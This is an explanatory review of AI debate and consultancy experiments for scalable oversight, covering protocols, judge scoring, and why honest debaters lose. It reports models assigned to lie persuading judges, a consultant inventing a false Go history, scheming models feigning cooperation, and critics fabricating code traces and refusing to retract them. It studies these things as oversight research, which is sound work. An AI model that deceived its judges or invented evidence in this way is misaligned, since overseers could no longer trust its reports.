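# How often honest debaters fail in language model debate experiments, and why

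## What debate experiments test and what counts as an honest debater failing

Debate is a proposed method for supervising AI systems on questions whose answers the supervisor cannot check. Two experts, human or AI, argue for opposing answers, and a judge who knows less than them decides between them. Researchers test the method on questions whose answers they already know, so they can count how often the judge picks the wrong answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) uses several judges per debate, while earlier experiments used one. Sometimes the expert arguing for the correct answer loses, and sometimes that expert's own mistakes are part of the reason.

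The idea comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which sorts tasks by how hard they are to supervise. People can demonstrate some tasks. Others, such as a robot's backflip, they cannot perform but can recognise when done well. For harder tasks they can do neither, because an answer may contain a flaw too subtle to notice. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but the person then has to judge whether it is real, and the criticism may also be flawed. Researchers call the general problem scalable oversight. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) requires an oversight method to stay reliable even when the overseer cannot reproduce the reasoning under review.

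Irving and colleagues propose a zero-sum game in which two agents see a question and each state an answer. The agents then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If so, an agent that lies should expect its opponent to expose it, and the best strategy is to tell the truth as convincingly as possible. Irving and colleagues treat this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

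"AI Safety via Debate" illustrates debate with a question about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to consider every argument about every destination, because two strong opponents will steer the debate to the point that decides it. But if Bob doesn't know about the expedited service, he loses even if Bali is the right answer.

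The theory assumes optimal play. Irving and colleagues prove that, with a simple algorithm in place of the human judge, optimal debaters can settle any question in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. They knew that no practical system plays optimally. They hoped that near-optimal agents would be "sometimes missing arguments but not intentionally misleading the human", but admitted that this was far from a solid argument.

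Unlike in most later experiments, nobody in their game has to lie. Each agent chooses its own answer, and both may choose the same one. For experiments, though, the paper proposes naming one agent honest and the other a liar in advance. If the honest agent beats every liar, honesty is the winning strategy, and an agent trained to play optimally would end up honest. Systems cleverer than the judge mostly did not exist at the time, so the paper also proposes simulating them by letting the debaters see something the judge cannot, a design researchers call information asymmetry.

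### One debate and one consultancy, step by step

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes a protocol that later studies adapted. It uses hard reading-comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. The debaters have the story, but the judge doesn't. Each question has a correct answer and a tempting wrong one, and the two debaters are randomly assigned opposing answers to defend.

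The judge first reads the question and writes down how probable each answer seems. Both debaters then write opening statements without seeing each other's. After that, the judge, debater A and debater B take turns. A debater gets 750 characters per turn, of which up to 250 may be verbatim quotations from the story. The interface highlights these so that the judge knows they are genuine. On each turn, the judge can ask questions or say what would be convincing, and updates the probabilities, which the debaters can see. The judge decides when to stop, and the final probabilities are the verdict. The judge sees neither debater's latest speech until both are in, because the dishonest debater often takes longer to write and the delay would reveal which one is dishonest.

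Scores give everyone a reason to try. The judge's score is

$$S_{judge} = \log_2(p) - 0.05\,t$$

where *p* is the final probability on the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Full confidence in the right answer costs nothing, a fifty-fifty verdict scores −1, and confidence in the wrong answer costs a great deal more. The small charge per round stops the judge from prolonging the debate until the debaters have quoted the whole story. Each debater's score is the logarithm of the final probability on the answer that debater defended, with no charge for length.

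Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, use language models as the debaters. In each of three rounds, the two models write up to 150 words each at the same time, having seen only the earlier rounds. Software compares every quotation with the story and marks exact matches as verified, and the judge is told to trust only those. In the basic version, the judge reads the finished transcript and picks an answer. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, add questions in mathematics, coding and logic where nothing is hidden from the judge, which is simply a weaker model than the debaters.

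The experiments compare debate with consultancy, which uses the same kind of question and the same two answers but only one expert, the consultant. The consultant is randomly assigned the correct or the incorrect answer. The judge and consultant take turns, and the judge must decide whether to believe the consultant. Michael and colleagues double the consultant's character limits so that a round contains as much text as a round of debate. Khan and colleagues, like Kenton and colleagues, run every question twice, once with the consultant on each side, and average the judge's accuracy across the two runs.

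Consultancy is meant to imitate a bad case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the common training method in which people rate a model's outputs and the model learns to produce what they rate highly. If the raters can't tell true from false, the model learns to sound right. Consultancy deliberately makes this worse by having the expert argue for the wrong answer half the time. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, object that a consultant forced to defend an answer it would never endorse can be an artificially weak baseline for debate. Open debate and open consultancy address this objection by letting an expert choose its side.

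### Honest by position

In these experiments, a debater or consultant is called honest if assigned to argue for the correct answer and dishonest if assigned to argue for the incorrect one. The labels don't depend on what the participant believes.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* that a speaker must believe a claim is false to lie, and that a model assigned the true answer need not believe it. An honest debater that has misread the story may think it was assigned the wrong answer, and so argue for the truth while believing that it is misleading the judge. The dishonest debater can also sincerely believe its false answer. This is a problem for the founding claim about lies, because a debater that is sincerely wrong doesn't have the liar's handicap and may argue as effectively as its opponent.

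Even an honest debater that knows the answer has to find the passage that supports it in a story of several thousand words, cut the passage to fit the quotation limit, and anticipate how the opponent will explain it away. It can do any of this badly. It can also say false things, by accident or on purpose, in support of a true answer.

### Completeness and soundness error

The mathematical theory of debate uses "honest" in a stricter sense. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, have one prover, A, defend a claim *x* and another, B, dispute it. A verifier V then outputs 1 to accept the claim or 0 to reject it. The protocol prescribes a strategy for A when the claim is true and for B when it is false, and a prover is honest if it follows that strategy. The protocol has completeness *c* and soundness *s* when

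$$x \text{ true:} \quad \Pr[V = 1] \ge c \quad \text{with A honest, whatever B does}$$

$$x \text{ false:} \quad \Pr[V = 1] \le s \quad \text{with B honest, whatever A does}$$

where *c* is above one half and *s* below it. Completeness error is the probability that the verifier rejects a correct claim although its defender follows the honest strategy, and the first line caps it at 1 − *c*. Soundness error is the probability that the verifier accepts an incorrect claim despite an honest opponent, and the second line caps it at *s*. Either way an honest prover has lost.

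An experiment measures neither of these directly. The definitions assume that the honest side carries out its strategy correctly, and they cover every possible opponent, including the strongest. In an experiment, the honest debater may make mistakes, which raises the measured loss rate. It also faces only one dishonest debater, who may make mistakes too, which lowers the rate. The observed loss rate could therefore be higher or lower than the theoretical error.

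There is a second complication, which is that most debate experiments cannot tell the two errors apart. Call the correct answer X and the incorrect one Y. The judge has to choose one. A judge who picks Y has rejected a correct claim, that the answer is X, and in the same act has accepted an incorrect one, that the answer is Y:

$$\Pr[\text{judge rejects X}] = \Pr[\text{judge accepts Y}]$$

An honest debater's loss counts as a failure of completeness or of soundness depending only on which answer is called "the claim". In consultancy, the two failures are distinct, because disbelieving an honest consultant is a different event from believing a dishonest one. Averaging accuracy over honest and dishonest consultants hides this difference.

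Accept-or-reject designs measure the two kinds of error separately. In the proposer-critic debate of Elasky and colleagues, one model produces an answer, a second agrees or disagrees with it, and the judge accepts or rejects it. Rejecting a correct answer is a false negative, and accepting an incorrect one is a false positive. The difference matters to Elasky and colleagues because they want to use the verdicts as training rewards. A false positive teaches a model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while a false negative only withholds a reward the model had earned.

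These rates still aren't completeness and soundness error in the strict sense. If the proposer is wrong and the critic agrees, neither is defending the truth, so a false positive in that case doesn't mean an honest debater lost. Assigned-answer debates always have an honest debater, so they make it easier to study how honest debaters fail.

### The three rates

Suppose researchers run *N* debates and the judge picks the incorrect answer in *W* of them. Reviewers read those *W* transcripts and tag *M* of them as containing a mistake by the honest debater. Three quantities can be calculated from these counts.

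- The **loss rate of the correct side** is *W/N*, the share of all debates in which the judge picks the incorrect answer, whatever the cause.
- The **honest-error share** is *M/W*, the share of lost debates in which reviewers tagged a mistake by the honest debater.
- The **honest-error rate** is the share of all debates that the correct side lost with such a mistake present:

$$\frac{M}{N} = \frac{W}{N} \times \frac{M}{W}$$

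In an invented example, the judge gets 30 of 200 debates wrong, and reviewers find an honest debater's mistake in 12 of those 30. The loss rate is 15% (30 of 200), the honest-error share is 40% (12 of 30) and the honest-error rate is 6% (12 of 200). Treating the 40% as a share of all debates would overstate the honest-error rate more than sixfold.

Even the 6% figure does not show how often a debater's mistake decided the debate, because a tag records only that the mistake was present. Michael and colleagues let reviewers attach several tags to one transcript, so some of those 12 debates might also contain a serious error by the judge, who might have gone wrong even without the debater's mistake. There is also no control group. If reviewers read only the lost debates, nobody knows how many of the 170 won debates contain the same kind of mistake. If such mistakes were just as common there,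 they would be a poor explanation for the losses.

### Four reasons the correct side loses

The honest debater may have made a mistake by leaving out the decisive passage, ignoring the opponent's best point, saying something false, or writing too confusingly for a careful judge to follow. In principle, a better debater would avoid all of these mistakes.

An honest debater may also lose because the judge, rather than the debater, made a mistake, such as missing a clear argument, trusting an intuition that the dishonest debater was playing to, or stopping the debate before anyone could answer the last speech. Irving and colleagues worried early on that people tend to evaluate arguments by what they already believe, and that some debates would be so long that a judge could follow only a few statements at a time.

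An honest debater sometimes loses because the question is faulty. The question may assume something that never happens in the story, or the answer key may be wrong. The loss still counts against the honest debater, although the judge may have been right about the story. Michael and colleagues tell judges to look for the answer that the question's writer marked as correct, so debaters given a faulty question end up arguing about what the writer had in mind.

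Some correct answers are also too hard to demonstrate within the rules. The evidence may be many faint hints spread across the story, with no quotable sentence among them, or the two answers may differ only slightly in meaning. The extreme case is the obfuscated argument, a false argument whose flaw not even an honest expert can feasibly find.

These types of failure are not sharply separated, and the distinction between debater error and judge error depends on the debate's rules. Suppose the honest debater gets a minor detail wrong, the opponent exposes it, and the judge rejects the debater's whole case. In Irving and colleagues' version, refuting one of an opponent's arguments is enough to win, so only the debater has made a mistake. Michael and colleagues deliberately don't ask judges to punish every exposed falsehood as heavily as possible, because honest debaters make mistakes. Under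 their instructions, a judge who overreacts has also made an error, and the transcript should carry both tags.

Distinguishing a debater's mistake from a case too hard to demonstrate is more difficult, because the reviewer has to imagine a debate that never took place. They must think of a better argument, fit it into the same space, and guess whether this judge would have accepted it. Michael and colleagues describe the same problem in spotting dishonest debaters' mistakes. A reviewer with the full story and no deadline will sometimes find a quotation that no debater could reasonably have found in time, and will sometimes miss the argument that would have won.

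## How honest experts fare without an opponent or when they choose their side

When the correct side loses a debate, it's hard to tell how much of the loss is due to the opponent's skill and how much to the honest debater's difficulty arguing a true case. In consultancy there is no opponent, so an honest consultant only has to answer the judge's questions. If the judge still picks the wrong answer, the fault lies with the consultant, the judge or the question.

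Accuracy averaged over both kinds of consultant doesn't show how often this happens. Let *h* be the share of honest consultants the judge believes, *d* the share of dishonest consultants the judge believes, and *c* the share of sessions in which the consultant is honest. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = c\,h + (1-c)(1-d)$$

and the honest consultant's loss rate is 1 − *h*. Standard consultancy sets *c* to one half, which gives

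$$\text{accuracy} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + h - d)$$

A judge who believes every consultant and a judge who believes none both score 50%, but honest consultants never lose to the first and always lose to the second.

### Why judges doubt a consultant who is right

Michael and colleagues ran 76 consultancies with GPT-4 as the consultant and human judges. The judges were right 74% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the correct answer and 87% of the time when it argued for the incorrect one. The honest consultant therefore lost 26% of its sessions, twice the share that the dishonest one won. With roughly 38 sessions on each side, the 13-point difference is only about one and a half standard errors, so it could be chance.

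Michael and colleagues offer a tentative explanation. A judge who catches the model in a clumsy lie, or gets it to produce a good argument for the other answer, has strong evidence that it is defending the wrong side. An honest consultant gives the judge no equally strong evidence that it is defending the right side, because the judge can't rule out having missed a lie.

In a transcript printed by Kenton and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Pro plays both consultant and judge, and the judge catches the consultant in a lie. The consultant has to argue that an AI first beat a professional Go player in 1996 (the correct answer is 2016). When the judge asks which program won and against whom, the consultant names a program, Handtalk, but no opponent, and says that records from the period are hard to access. The judge decides that the claim has no basis. An honest consultant could have named AlphaGo and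 Lee Sedol at once, but a judge that couldn't check the answer would have found two invented names just as satisfactory.

Lingering doubt explains a judge's low confidence better than it explains a wrong verdict. Suppose questioning exposes a dishonest consultant with probability *q* and never wrongly exposes an honest one. If half of all consultants are honest and the judge has caught nothing, the probability that this one is honest is

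$$\frac{1/2}{1/2 + (1-q)/2} = \frac{1}{2-q}$$

This value is above one half whenever *q* is above zero, and it is two thirds when *q* = 0.5. A judge who reasoned this way would feel unsure but still side with the consultant.

Something else must have made honest GPT-4 lose a quarter of its sessions, and the most likely cause is how it used evidence. It gave judges 169 characters of new quotation per round out of the 500 it was allowed, while human consultants gave 402. About a quarter of what it quoted was repeated, compared with 2% for the humans. Judges said it was difficult to get new passages from it, which a judge could easily mistake for evasion.

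### Honest human consultants

Human consultants were far better at lying, and deceived the judge 40% of the time when they argued for the incorrect answer. Judges were right in 74% of all 96 human consultancies, so if the two sides were about equally common, honest consultants lost about 12% of their sessions.

In the same experiment, honest human experts lost 16% of debates and 12% of consultancies, in which they had no opponent. Honest GPT-4 lost 22% of debates and 26% of consultancies. Neither difference is large enough to distinguish from noise. The advantage of human debate over human consultancy comes almost entirely from the dishonest side, which won 40% of the time without an opponent and 16% with one.

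The reviewers' tags on the lost human consultancies fit this pattern. In 52% of them, the judge couldn't extract the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 20%, an honest consultant failed to present important evidence. Reviewers tagged the same mistake by the honest debater in 46% of the human debates that the correct side lost. Comparing the two percentages is misleading, because only half of all consultancies have an honest consultant who could make the mistake. About 25 of the 96 sessions ended in a wrong verdict, so 20% is five sessions. If the sessions were split evenly between honest and dishonest consultants, judges disbelieved only about six honest consultants. In that case, honest human consultants used evidence poorly in nearly every session they lost.

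That is five of the 48 sessions in which an expert argued for the truth, or about 10%. The figure for human debates is 46% of 16%, or about 7%. Because the counts are tiny and the even split is an assumption, the two rates are best read as similar. Skilled people who could read the whole story sometimes failed to show the judge the right passage, whether or not anyone was arguing against them.

### Persuasive consultants

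Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo as the consultant, sampled 16 candidate arguments each time, and kept the one a preference model rated most persuasive. Human judges were 78% accurate in consultancy and 88% in debate, while language-model judges were 54% accurate in consultancy and 76% in debate. By the formula above, 54% means the language-model judges believed correct consultants only 8 percentage points more often than incorrect ones.

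| Consultancy | Accuracy | Honest believed (*h*) | Dishonest believed (*d*) | *h* − *d* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 consultant, human judges | 80% | 74% | 13% | 61 points |
| Michael and colleagues, human consultant, human judges | 74% | about 88% | 40% | about 48 points |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo consultant, human judges | 78% | – | – | 56 points |
| Khan and colleagues, GPT-4-Turbo consultant, language-model judges | 54% | – | – | 8 points |

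Khan and colleagues also varied how many arguments the consultant could choose from. As the number rose, consultants for the incorrect answer gained more in persuasiveness than consultants for the correct one, and the judge's accuracy fell. A consultant who always convinced the judge would leave accuracy at 50%, and Khan and colleagues add that point by hand when they fit a line to the trend. Accuracy therefore falls because dishonest consultants catch up with honest ones, not because honest ones do worse.

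### Why random assignment flatters debate

Michael and colleagues chose the fifty-fifty assignment so that in consultancy, as in debate, the judge starts with no reason to favour either answer. They note that a model trained on human feedback might be right more than half the time. *AI Debate Aids Assessment* (2025) still uses the fifty-fifty assignment, with human judges who hold mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 and climate change.

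Random assignment makes consultancy a weak competitor in two ways. The expert is wrong half the time by design, so trusting it is worthless, whereas anyone who trusts a real assistant that is right 88% of the time will be right 88% of the time. Random assignment also prevents a knowledgeable expert from telling the judge which answer it would pick, which is the most useful information it could give. Kenton and colleagues concede that beating this baseline is limited evidence for debate.

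Some of the doubt that honest consultants face in these experiments also comes from the convention of randomly assigning half of all consultants to lie. In the calculation above, a judge who expects that split and finds nothing wrong during questioning should be 67% sure that the consultant is honest when *q* is 0.5. A judge who expected 88% of consultants to be honest should be 94% sure after the same questioning.

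### Letting the expert choose

Fabien Roger's *Open consultancy* (2024) proposes letting an AI choose which answer to defend, even when it knows more than its supervisors and may be scheming (pretending to cooperate while pursuing its own aims). Roger argues that this can work provided developers train the system to produce answers and justifications that are as convincing as possible. The system then has an incentive to pick the answer it can defend best. If true answers are generally easier to defend to the judge, that will usually be the true one, even if the system would prefer people to believe something else.

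Akbir Khan, who led the experiments on persuasive consultants, disputed both that open consultancy is as robust against scheming as regular consultancy and that it is sometimes better than debate. He argued that non-experts will find it very hard to tell truth from lies when only one side speaks. He said he could write a plausible argument that the square root of 3 is rational and another that it is irrational, and a judge who saw only one would accept it. In a debate, the judge sees both arguments and can accept only one, so the judge has to compare them.

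Khan's objection is strongest on questions where both answers can be made to look equally good in isolation, because an expert trained to convince then has no incentive to prefer the truth. Roger's incentive remains on questions where a false answer requires visibly strained arguments even without an opponent, as the 1996 Go claim did. Finding out which kind of question is more common would require training a consultant to be convincing and observing which side it learns to take.

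### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues ran the first large comparison of assigned and open versions, using 128 questions from each of nine question sets and about five million model calls in total. In three sets, the experts could read a text that the judge could not: the science-fiction stories used in earlier debate studies, short Wikipedia articles, and hard science questions accompanied by an expert's explanation. Five others had no hidden text and covered college subjects, school mathematics worked out in code, formal logic, common misconceptions, and the same hard science questions without the explanation. The ninth combined text and images.

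Gemini 1.5 Pro played the debaters and consultants. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge the image questions. Debates lasted three rounds. In each round, each debater drafted four arguments and submitted the one that Gemini 1.5 Pro rated most persuasive.

When experts were assigned sides, debate gave higher accuracy than consultancy on all types of task. Its advantage over a judge answering alone was less consistent. When the experts had a text the judge couldn't see, debate helped every judge except Gemma 7B, but every judge did better when simply given the text. When nothing was hidden, debate helped GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemini 1.5 Pro less accurate. Debate must have changed more of Gemini 1.5 Pro's answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right, even though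 an equally capable model defended the right answer each time.

Poor debating by the honest side seldom caused such losses. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly, 12 on formal logic and 12 on common misconceptions. In the logic debates, 11 losses came from the judge's faulty reasoning, often after the honest debater had correctly pointed out the flaw in the opponent's argument, and one came from poor honest debating. In the debates on common misconceptions, six losses came from ambiguous questions, which the dishonest debater exploited. Two came from clearly poor honest debating, two from an inattentive judge, one from a logical error by the judge, and one from a question that nobody could settle without outside information.

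That makes an honest-error share of 3 in 24, or 12.5%, far below the 46% for poor use of evidence alone in Michael and colleagues' human debates over a hidden story. This must be partly because the judge here had the same information as the debaters, so the honest side couldn't lose by failing to reveal a passage. The sample is small, though, and covers two of the nine tasks and a single judge.

More chances to argue didn't noticeably help the honest side either. Cutting debates from three rounds to one had no significant effect on accuracy, and neither did letting one debater reply to the other within a round. Asking judges to reason in writing before deciding either made no difference or made results worse. Kenton and colleagues suspect that weak judges who work through the question themselves then ignore better reasoning from the experts.

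### When the expert picks the wrong side

For the open versions, Kenton and colleagues asked Gemini 1.5 Pro each question directly and took its answer as its choice of side. They applied these choices to existing sessions instead of running new ones. They kept only the consultancies in which the assigned answer matched the model's own. In each debate, they labelled the debater with the matching answer the protagonist and the other the antagonist. The model chose correctly on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of those without one and 71% of those with images.

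In open consultancy, the judges were about equally convinced whether the consultant had chosen correctly or not. In terms of the formula, *h* and *d* were nearly the same, which means that the judge was adding nothing. If a judge agrees with the consultant at a fixed rate *a* regardless of the truth, accuracy becomes

$$c\,a + (1-c)(1-a)$$

which, for any expert who is right more than half the time, is highest when *a* is 1. The judge's best policy is to agree every time and inherit the expert's 88%, 84% or 71%. Any scepticism falls mostly on experts who are right. A judge who rejected one answer in ten at random on the hidden-text tasks would throw out about seven correct answers for every incorrect one (8.8 against 1.2 per hundred).

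In open debate, judges sided with a correct protagonist slightly less often than they had with a correct consultant, but they rejected an incorrect protagonist's answer much more often than an incorrect consultant's. The paper plots these accuracies without tabulating them, so it shows only the direction and rough size of the differences.

Roger wasn't surprised that open consultancy did poorly when the consultant was mistaken. In the online discussion of the paper by Kenton and colleagues, he said the method extracts what a model believes, so it cannot catch the model's mistakes. His questions about an early version of the results also led the team to find a bug in how it had selected the sessions and to publish corrected plots.

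The experiment is a limited test of his proposal for two reasons. First, the consultant argued for an assigned answer that happened to match its own, and nobody had trained it to be convincing, so the incentive at the centre of the proposal was absent. Second, the questions that consultants got wrong were probably harder than average. Kenton and colleagues suggest that this is why judges detected false answers less often in open consultancy than in the assigned version, where a coin flip often gave the consultant a false answer to an easy question.

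### What an opponent adds and what it costs

An opponent mostly hurts an expert who is right, because it gives the judge a reason to doubt a correct answer. Judges in open debate did side with correct protagonists a little less often. But an opponent also gives the expert credibility for claims it can't fully document. Michael and colleagues suggest that a judge can give some weight to a debater's unsupported claim if an informed opponent has failed to refute it, whereas a consultant has to back everything with quotations. Human debates averaged 2.7 rounds and consultancies 4.0, even though consultants quoted more of the story per round. Judges' probabilities also matched their actual accuracy more closely in debates.

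The gain in overall accuracy comes from cases in which the expert is wrong. Suppose that adding an opponent lowers the judge's acceptance of correct experts by *x* points and raises the rejection of incorrect ones by *g* points. Accuracy improves only if

$$\frac{g}{x} > \frac{c}{1-c}$$

Under fifty-fifty assignment, the right-hand side is 1, and debate easily beats consultancy. At the rates at which Gemini 1.5 Pro chose the correct side, the opponent has to raise the share of wrong experts caught by about 7 points for every point of trust lost in right ones on hidden-text tasks, about 5 on tasks where nothing was hidden, and about 2.5 on image questions. The results partly follow this order. Open consultancy was more accurate than debate on hidden-text tasks. On the other tasks, the two were about equal for the strongest judge, but weaker judges still did better with consultancy.

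Accuracy counts rejecting a true answer and accepting a false one as equally bad, but someone using the verdicts as training rewards may not want to. Open consultancy would have rewarded the model's false answers at about the same rate as its true ones. To avoid that, it may be acceptable for a correct expert to lose occasionally, particularly since such losses become rarer as the questions get harder and the expert is wrong more often.

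When the protagonist picks the wrong answer, the antagonist that supplies this protection becomes the honest debater. In these experiments the antagonist was another copy of the same model, so it was defending the correct answer to a question that it would have answered incorrectly if asked directly.

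## When the debater is itself mistaken or abandons a correct answer

A debater that has to work out the answer for itself can end up arguing for the wrong side, even if it is sincere. This can't happen to a debater assigned the correct answer, although it can still argue badly. Real oversight would resemble the first case, because nobody would know the correct answer in advance to assign it.

Elasky and colleagues measured such mistakes in proposer-critic debate, where the critic may agree or disagree with the proposer's solution. After the critic declares its position, neither model may switch sides, and the two write two rounds of speeches for a weaker judge. Both can win, and both lose if the solution is wrong and the critic misses the error. In Kenton and colleagues' open debates, the second debater always had to oppose the first, so it could never endorse a mistake.

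If the solution is correct, the proposer is the honest debater. If it is wrong, only the critic can be, and only by disagreeing.

The tasks were 976 competitive-programming problems from CodeContests+ and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. In each puzzle, the solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and produce one more grid exactly. The judge saw everything the debaters saw but was worse at the task. For example, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles on its own, while its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6 on the same puzzles. On the programming problems, Qwen3.5-35B judged Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3-4B judged Qwen3.5-35B, and gpt-oss-20B judged gpt-oss-120B. The number before each B is the model's size in billions of parameters.

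### Scoring the judge

Most of the solutions were correct, so a judge that accepted everything would have looked fairly accurate. Elasky and colleagues therefore scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising correct solutions and recognising incorrect ones. Let *TP* be the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, *TN* the number of incorrect ones it rejects, *FP* the number of incorrect ones it accepts and *FN* the number of correct ones it rejects. Then

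$$F_1^{\text{correct}} = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN}, \qquad F_1^{\text{incorrect}} = \frac{2TN}{2TN + FP + FN}$$

and macro-F1 is the average of the two. A judge that accepted every solution by Opus 4.6 would be right about 61% of the time, but its macro-F1 would be only 0.38, because its score on incorrect solutions would be zero.

Compared with open consultancy, which has no critic, debate raised macro-F1 by 14.0 points for both the larger Qwen pair and the Gemini pair, and by 15.7 for the Opus pair. It made no significant difference for gpt-oss (+1.4) or the smaller Qwen pair (−0.2), though the samples were too small to exclude gains of 3 to 5 points. With a simpler judge prompt, the larger Qwen pair gained only 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues consider the safer estimate.

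*When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, June 2026) presented the results again with added mathematics problems, and a commenter who had worked on earlier debate experiments raised two objections. One was that macro-F1 might favour debate merely because judges in consultancy accept more solutions. A judge that guesses at random scores lower on macro-F1 if it nearly always guesses "correct" than if it guesses each way half the time. Elasky and colleagues replied with plain accuracy figures, which showed that the gains were real but smaller, at 10.8 points for Gemini, 10.9 for Opus and 7.6 for the larger Qwen pair.

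The commenter also objected that a critic who is free to agree isn't an adversary, and that the setup was a scaffolded grader rather than a debate. The authors accepted that their version isn't adversarial. It therefore can't show how the judge would cope with a critic trying to mislead it. But a non-adversarial critic is better for studying honest mistakes. The prompts don't ask it to defend a falsehood, so most of its errors are probably sincere.

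### How often critics are wrong

Elasky and colleagues report each kind of error as a share of all debates. Critics endorsed a wrong solution in 7% to 20% of debates and disputed a correct one in 0.8% to 10.7%. Dividing the first figure by the share of solutions that were wrong, and the second by the share that were correct, gives the critic's error rate on each kind of solution. The table shows the judge's error rates, calculated the same way, with consultancy before the arrow and debate after it.

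| Debater and judge | Wrong solutions the critic endorsed | Correct solutions the critic disputed | Wrong solutions the judge accepted | Correct solutions the judge rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3 Flash (puzzles) | 22% | 1% | 49% → 22% | 1% → 0% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 (puzzles) | 51% | 3% | 70% → 47% | 4% → 1% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, 35B (code) | 27% | 5% | 61% → 33% | 5% → 5% |
| gpt-oss-120B, 20B (code) | 53% | 4% | 42% → 42% | 7% → 5% |
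| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B (code) | 37% | 16% | 38% → 43% | 16% → 12% |

The consultancy figures are approximate, especially for Gemini and the smaller Qwen pair, whose consultancies didn't cover exactly the same solutions as their debates.

Critics endorsed between a fifth and a half of the wrong solutions they read, which left those debates without an honest debater. Critics rarely disputed correct solutions, except in the smaller Qwen pair.

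The judge's errors roughly divide into rejecting correct solutions (failures of completeness) and accepting wrong ones (failures of soundness). A correct proposer lost at most 5% of debates in four of the five pairs and about 12% in the fifth, and adding a critic never made this noticeably worse. In the three pairs that benefited from debate, the improvement came from judges accepting wrong solutions 23 to 28 percentage points less often.

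Not all of these acceptances are soundness errors in the strict sense, because the critic had often agreed with the wrong solution. The published tables don't show how often the judge overruled a critic who had correctly objected, but they do give a minimum for the larger Qwen pair. Its judge accepted a wrong solution in 8.7% of debates, while its critic endorsed one in only 7.2%, so the judge overruled an honest critic's objection in at least 1.5% of debates. The critic may not have objected in any of the other acceptances.

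A critic's freedom to agree also helps proposers whose solutions are correct. When Opus 4.5 saw only a proposer's solution, it rejected 35% of correct solutions. When it also saw the critic's opening statement, it rejected about 1%, even though it saw no defence from the proposer. An opponent assigned to disagree would have had to attack those correct solutions.

### How a critic talks itself into a mistake

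When a critic endorsed a wrong solution, it had usually adopted the proposer's view of the problem. On a puzzle, for example, the critic would accept the proposer's rule and confirm that the grid followed it, without checking whether the rule fitted the examples. Elasky and colleagues call this frame inheritance and report it in 85% to 100% of the reviewed endorsements. Claude Opus reviewed the endorsements using a fixed questionnaire, and no human checked its labels, so the exact percentages may be off. In the code debates, the instructions may also have contributed, since they told the critic to agree with any reasonable solution.

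Critics that disputed correct programs often invented evidence. In one debate, the critic traced a correct program by hand but left out a step that lowers a counter at the end of each pass. It concluded that the program printed −1 instead of 3. The proposer pointed out the missing step, but the critic repeated the same trace.

The critic made a similar mistake in a puzzle debate between two copies of Opus 4.6. It worked out the right rule and predicted a row identical to the proposer's, but then misread the proposer's row, reported a 7 where there was a 6, and called the solution illegal. The proposer quoted the row again, but the critic didn't withdraw its claim. Mistakes of this kind were rare on puzzles (three in the two pairs combined), perhaps because the worked examples quickly expose an invented rule. A judge that can't run code has more difficulty detecting an invented program trace.

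Later speeches seldom corrected such mistakes. In the three pairs that benefited from debate, judges reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether they read the whole debate or only the solution and the critic's opening. The accuracy of the verdict therefore depends almost entirely on whether the critic's first opinion is right.

### When the judge can use a critic

Elasky and colleagues conclude that for debate to help, the critic must be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than the judge is when it sees only the solution, and the judge must check the critic's claims rather than just summarise them.

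The critic's macro-F1, calculated from the published counts, was about 0.90 against the judge's 0.72 in the Gemini pair, 0.74 against 0.62 in the Opus pair, and 0.86 against 0.66 in the larger Qwen pair. Both scored about 0.73 in the smaller Qwen pair. In the gpt-oss pair, the critic scored 0.73 and the judge 0.79, although the critic was a much larger version of the same model. This can happen even though every model was better at checking solutions than at producing them, because the smaller model's ability to check improves too.

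To test whether judges checked claims, the reviewer counted how often a judge that reached a correct verdict had done its own work, such as tracing the code. Among correct verdicts, judges in the three successful pairs did so in 91% to 100% of full debates. The gpt-oss judge did so in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, and the judge in the smaller Qwen pair did so in 67% of consultancies and 53% of debates.

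In one gpt-oss debate, the proposer's program printed 4 instead of 1 when the input was 0. The honest critic found this case but wrongly said that the program would print 0. The judge replied with a table claiming that the program had a special rule for an input of 0, which it didn't, and accepted the solution with 99% confidence. Reviewers who tag debater mistakes would have to tag the critic's error, although the verdict didn't depend on it.

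Both conditions held in the same three pairs and failed in the same two, so the experiment can't show which one matters. Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that both may simply reflect general ability. Checking may not explain the difference, because in the successful pairs the judge's score was within 3 points of the critic's, as it would also be if the judge copied the critic.

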